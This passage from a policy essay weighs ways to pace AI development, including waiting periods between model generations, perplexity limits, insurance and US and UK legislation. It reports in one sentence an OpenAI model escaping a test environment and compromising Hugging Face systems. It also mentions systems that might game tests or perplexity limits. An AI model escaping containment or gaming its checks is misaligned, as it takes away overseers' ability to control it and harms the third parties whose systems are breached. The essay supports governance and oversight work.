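A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models that each help build the next. Even if training were instantaneous, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. In the toy model of inherited errors, a two-month generation multiplied errors by 1.23. If the wait added its full length to each generation, that factor would fall to 1.17 with a 14-day wait, 1.01 with 60 days and 0.91 with 90 days, so only the 90-day wait would make old errors shrink from one generation to the next.

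However, each wait would probably delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both sets of estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

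Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each AI generation hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needs six more generations after self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. But Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes protect Anthropic's computers but don't show that its models are better aligned. They suggest that a delay can be useful even if it hardly slows AI progress, provided the developer spends the time looking for faults.

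A California bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the laboratories would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification. The caps would slow development, and the state would respond faster because officials could change them without a new law.

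### Rules agreed in advance

A rule that acts automatically saves time because people debate it before anything goes wrong. During the flash crash, the exchange's computers could pause trading without waiting for that debate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes something similar for AI. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. They could then stop at the limit without first agreeing that a particular model was dangerous.

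Such a rule is only as good as its measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game perplexity. A model that never used the letter Z might be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. Pachocki also acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues still think a numerical limit is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

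False alarms are another problem. The trading pause lasted five seconds, so an unnecessary one would have done little harm, but a halt to AI development could last for months. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. It would stop 16 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so about three out of four halts would be mistakes. Developers would then have good reason to demand a weaker test.

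A rule written quickly can also lock in a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that governments will soon try to control the pace of AI, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. If a law specifies the wrong measurement, companies have to follow it until the legislature amends the law. Letting an agency set such details makes them easier to correct, but the agency then has to keep up with the companies.

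The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed pre-release check. The check would bind developers only to the extent that the responsible US agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the staff and tools to assess every frontier model. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each produced a model every two months and each assessment took one team six weeks, CAISI would need three or four teams working year-round. It would need twice as many if the laboratories doubled their pace. AI tools could help the teams, much as automated review helps Anthropic's engineers, but the tools might miss the same errors as the models they assess.

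### Insurance

Pesce thinks insurers could enforce such rules faster than governments. An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. When it learns that a practice is more dangerous than it thought, it can raise the premium or refuse cover without waiting for a vote.

Insurers have successfully regulated industries in this way before. From the 1760s, surveyors from Lloyd's Register graded the soundness of ships, and insurers charged more to insure unsound ones. Their owners struggled to find cargo, generations before governments enforced similar standards. Fire insurers gave discounts for sprinklers, so factories installed them before the law required it. Some car insurers now use driving records to adjust prices every month.

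Pesce wants insurers to ask how many months an AI system takes to produce its next version and how many people must approve the change. Insurers would refuse to cover a system that retrained continuously without human approval. They could also require developers to prevent the system from accessing its tests and to use several different kinds of checker. Insurance could slow development by giving developers a financial reason to use human approval, and speed up correction by spreading new safety requirements quickly.

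Pesce acknowledges that relying on insurers could fail. Before 2008, banks across the Western financial system bought protection against mortgage losses from one company, AIG, which badly underestimated the risk. The US government committed $182 billion to rescue it. He therefore wants many insurers with independently built risk models, so that they don't all make the same mistake. Some losses would still be too large for any insurer to cover. For example, American companies would not build nuclear power reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added government cover on top of private insurance.

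Governments and militaries cover their own losses, so insurance premiums would not affect some of the most powerful AI systems. Insurers also lack records of AI systems failing together. They can base premiums only on whether a system meets its specification, so a system that met a specification with the wrong goal would seem low-risk.

The last two problems limit insurance to a fairly narrow role. Lloyd's Register could learn from shipwrecks, which were frequent and obvious. Insurers could likewise learn from deleted databases and faulty updates, but hidden misalignment might produce no claims until it caused a catastrophe. Ordinary policies can also go a year between price changes, much longer than the 5.2 months in the example. Pesce replies that this interval is customary and that insurers could shorten it.

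### How fast lawmakers are moving

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Measurements from lawmaking in 2026 suggest that politicians can write proposals quickly but take much longer to put them into effect.

In July, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). But in mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described another bill, planned by Representative Ro Khanna, that would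 ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

The proposal most relevant to speed is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release and before internal uses such as building a successor.

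The two other major bills would do less to control the pace of AI development. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills has become law.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. For comparison, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, and by June 2026 the company had added Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, roughly one every two months.

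| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| July incident to the AI Kill Switch Act | Days |
| SAFE AI Act outline to discussion draft | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's interval between these models | About 2 months |
| SAFE AI Act's passage to most of its measures | 18 months |

At that rate, Anthropic would produce seven or eight more models in the 18 months before most of the Act applied, though some might be revisions of earlier models instead of full generations. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that period. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period is less than a quarter of that period. The 18 months don't include the time Congress would need to pass the Act.

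International agreement looks slower still. In September, heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, responded in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, incident reports and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

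Some of this slowness improves the result. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, wants Congress to act swiftly but is asking experts to comment on the text. Their criticism can expose a bad rule before companies have to follow it. Skipping this step might save Congress a few months but leave it correcting the law for years. Amodei also wants clear procedures for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

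Emergency powers need less debate, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait. But officials must recognise an emergency before they can use such a power, and aviation regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying for months after its first crash.

Congress could therefore gain more by starting the evaluators' work early than by rushing the safety standards. Evaluators can look for problems before all the rules are final, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give evaluators access without a new law. The White House has also moved faster than Congress on this. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
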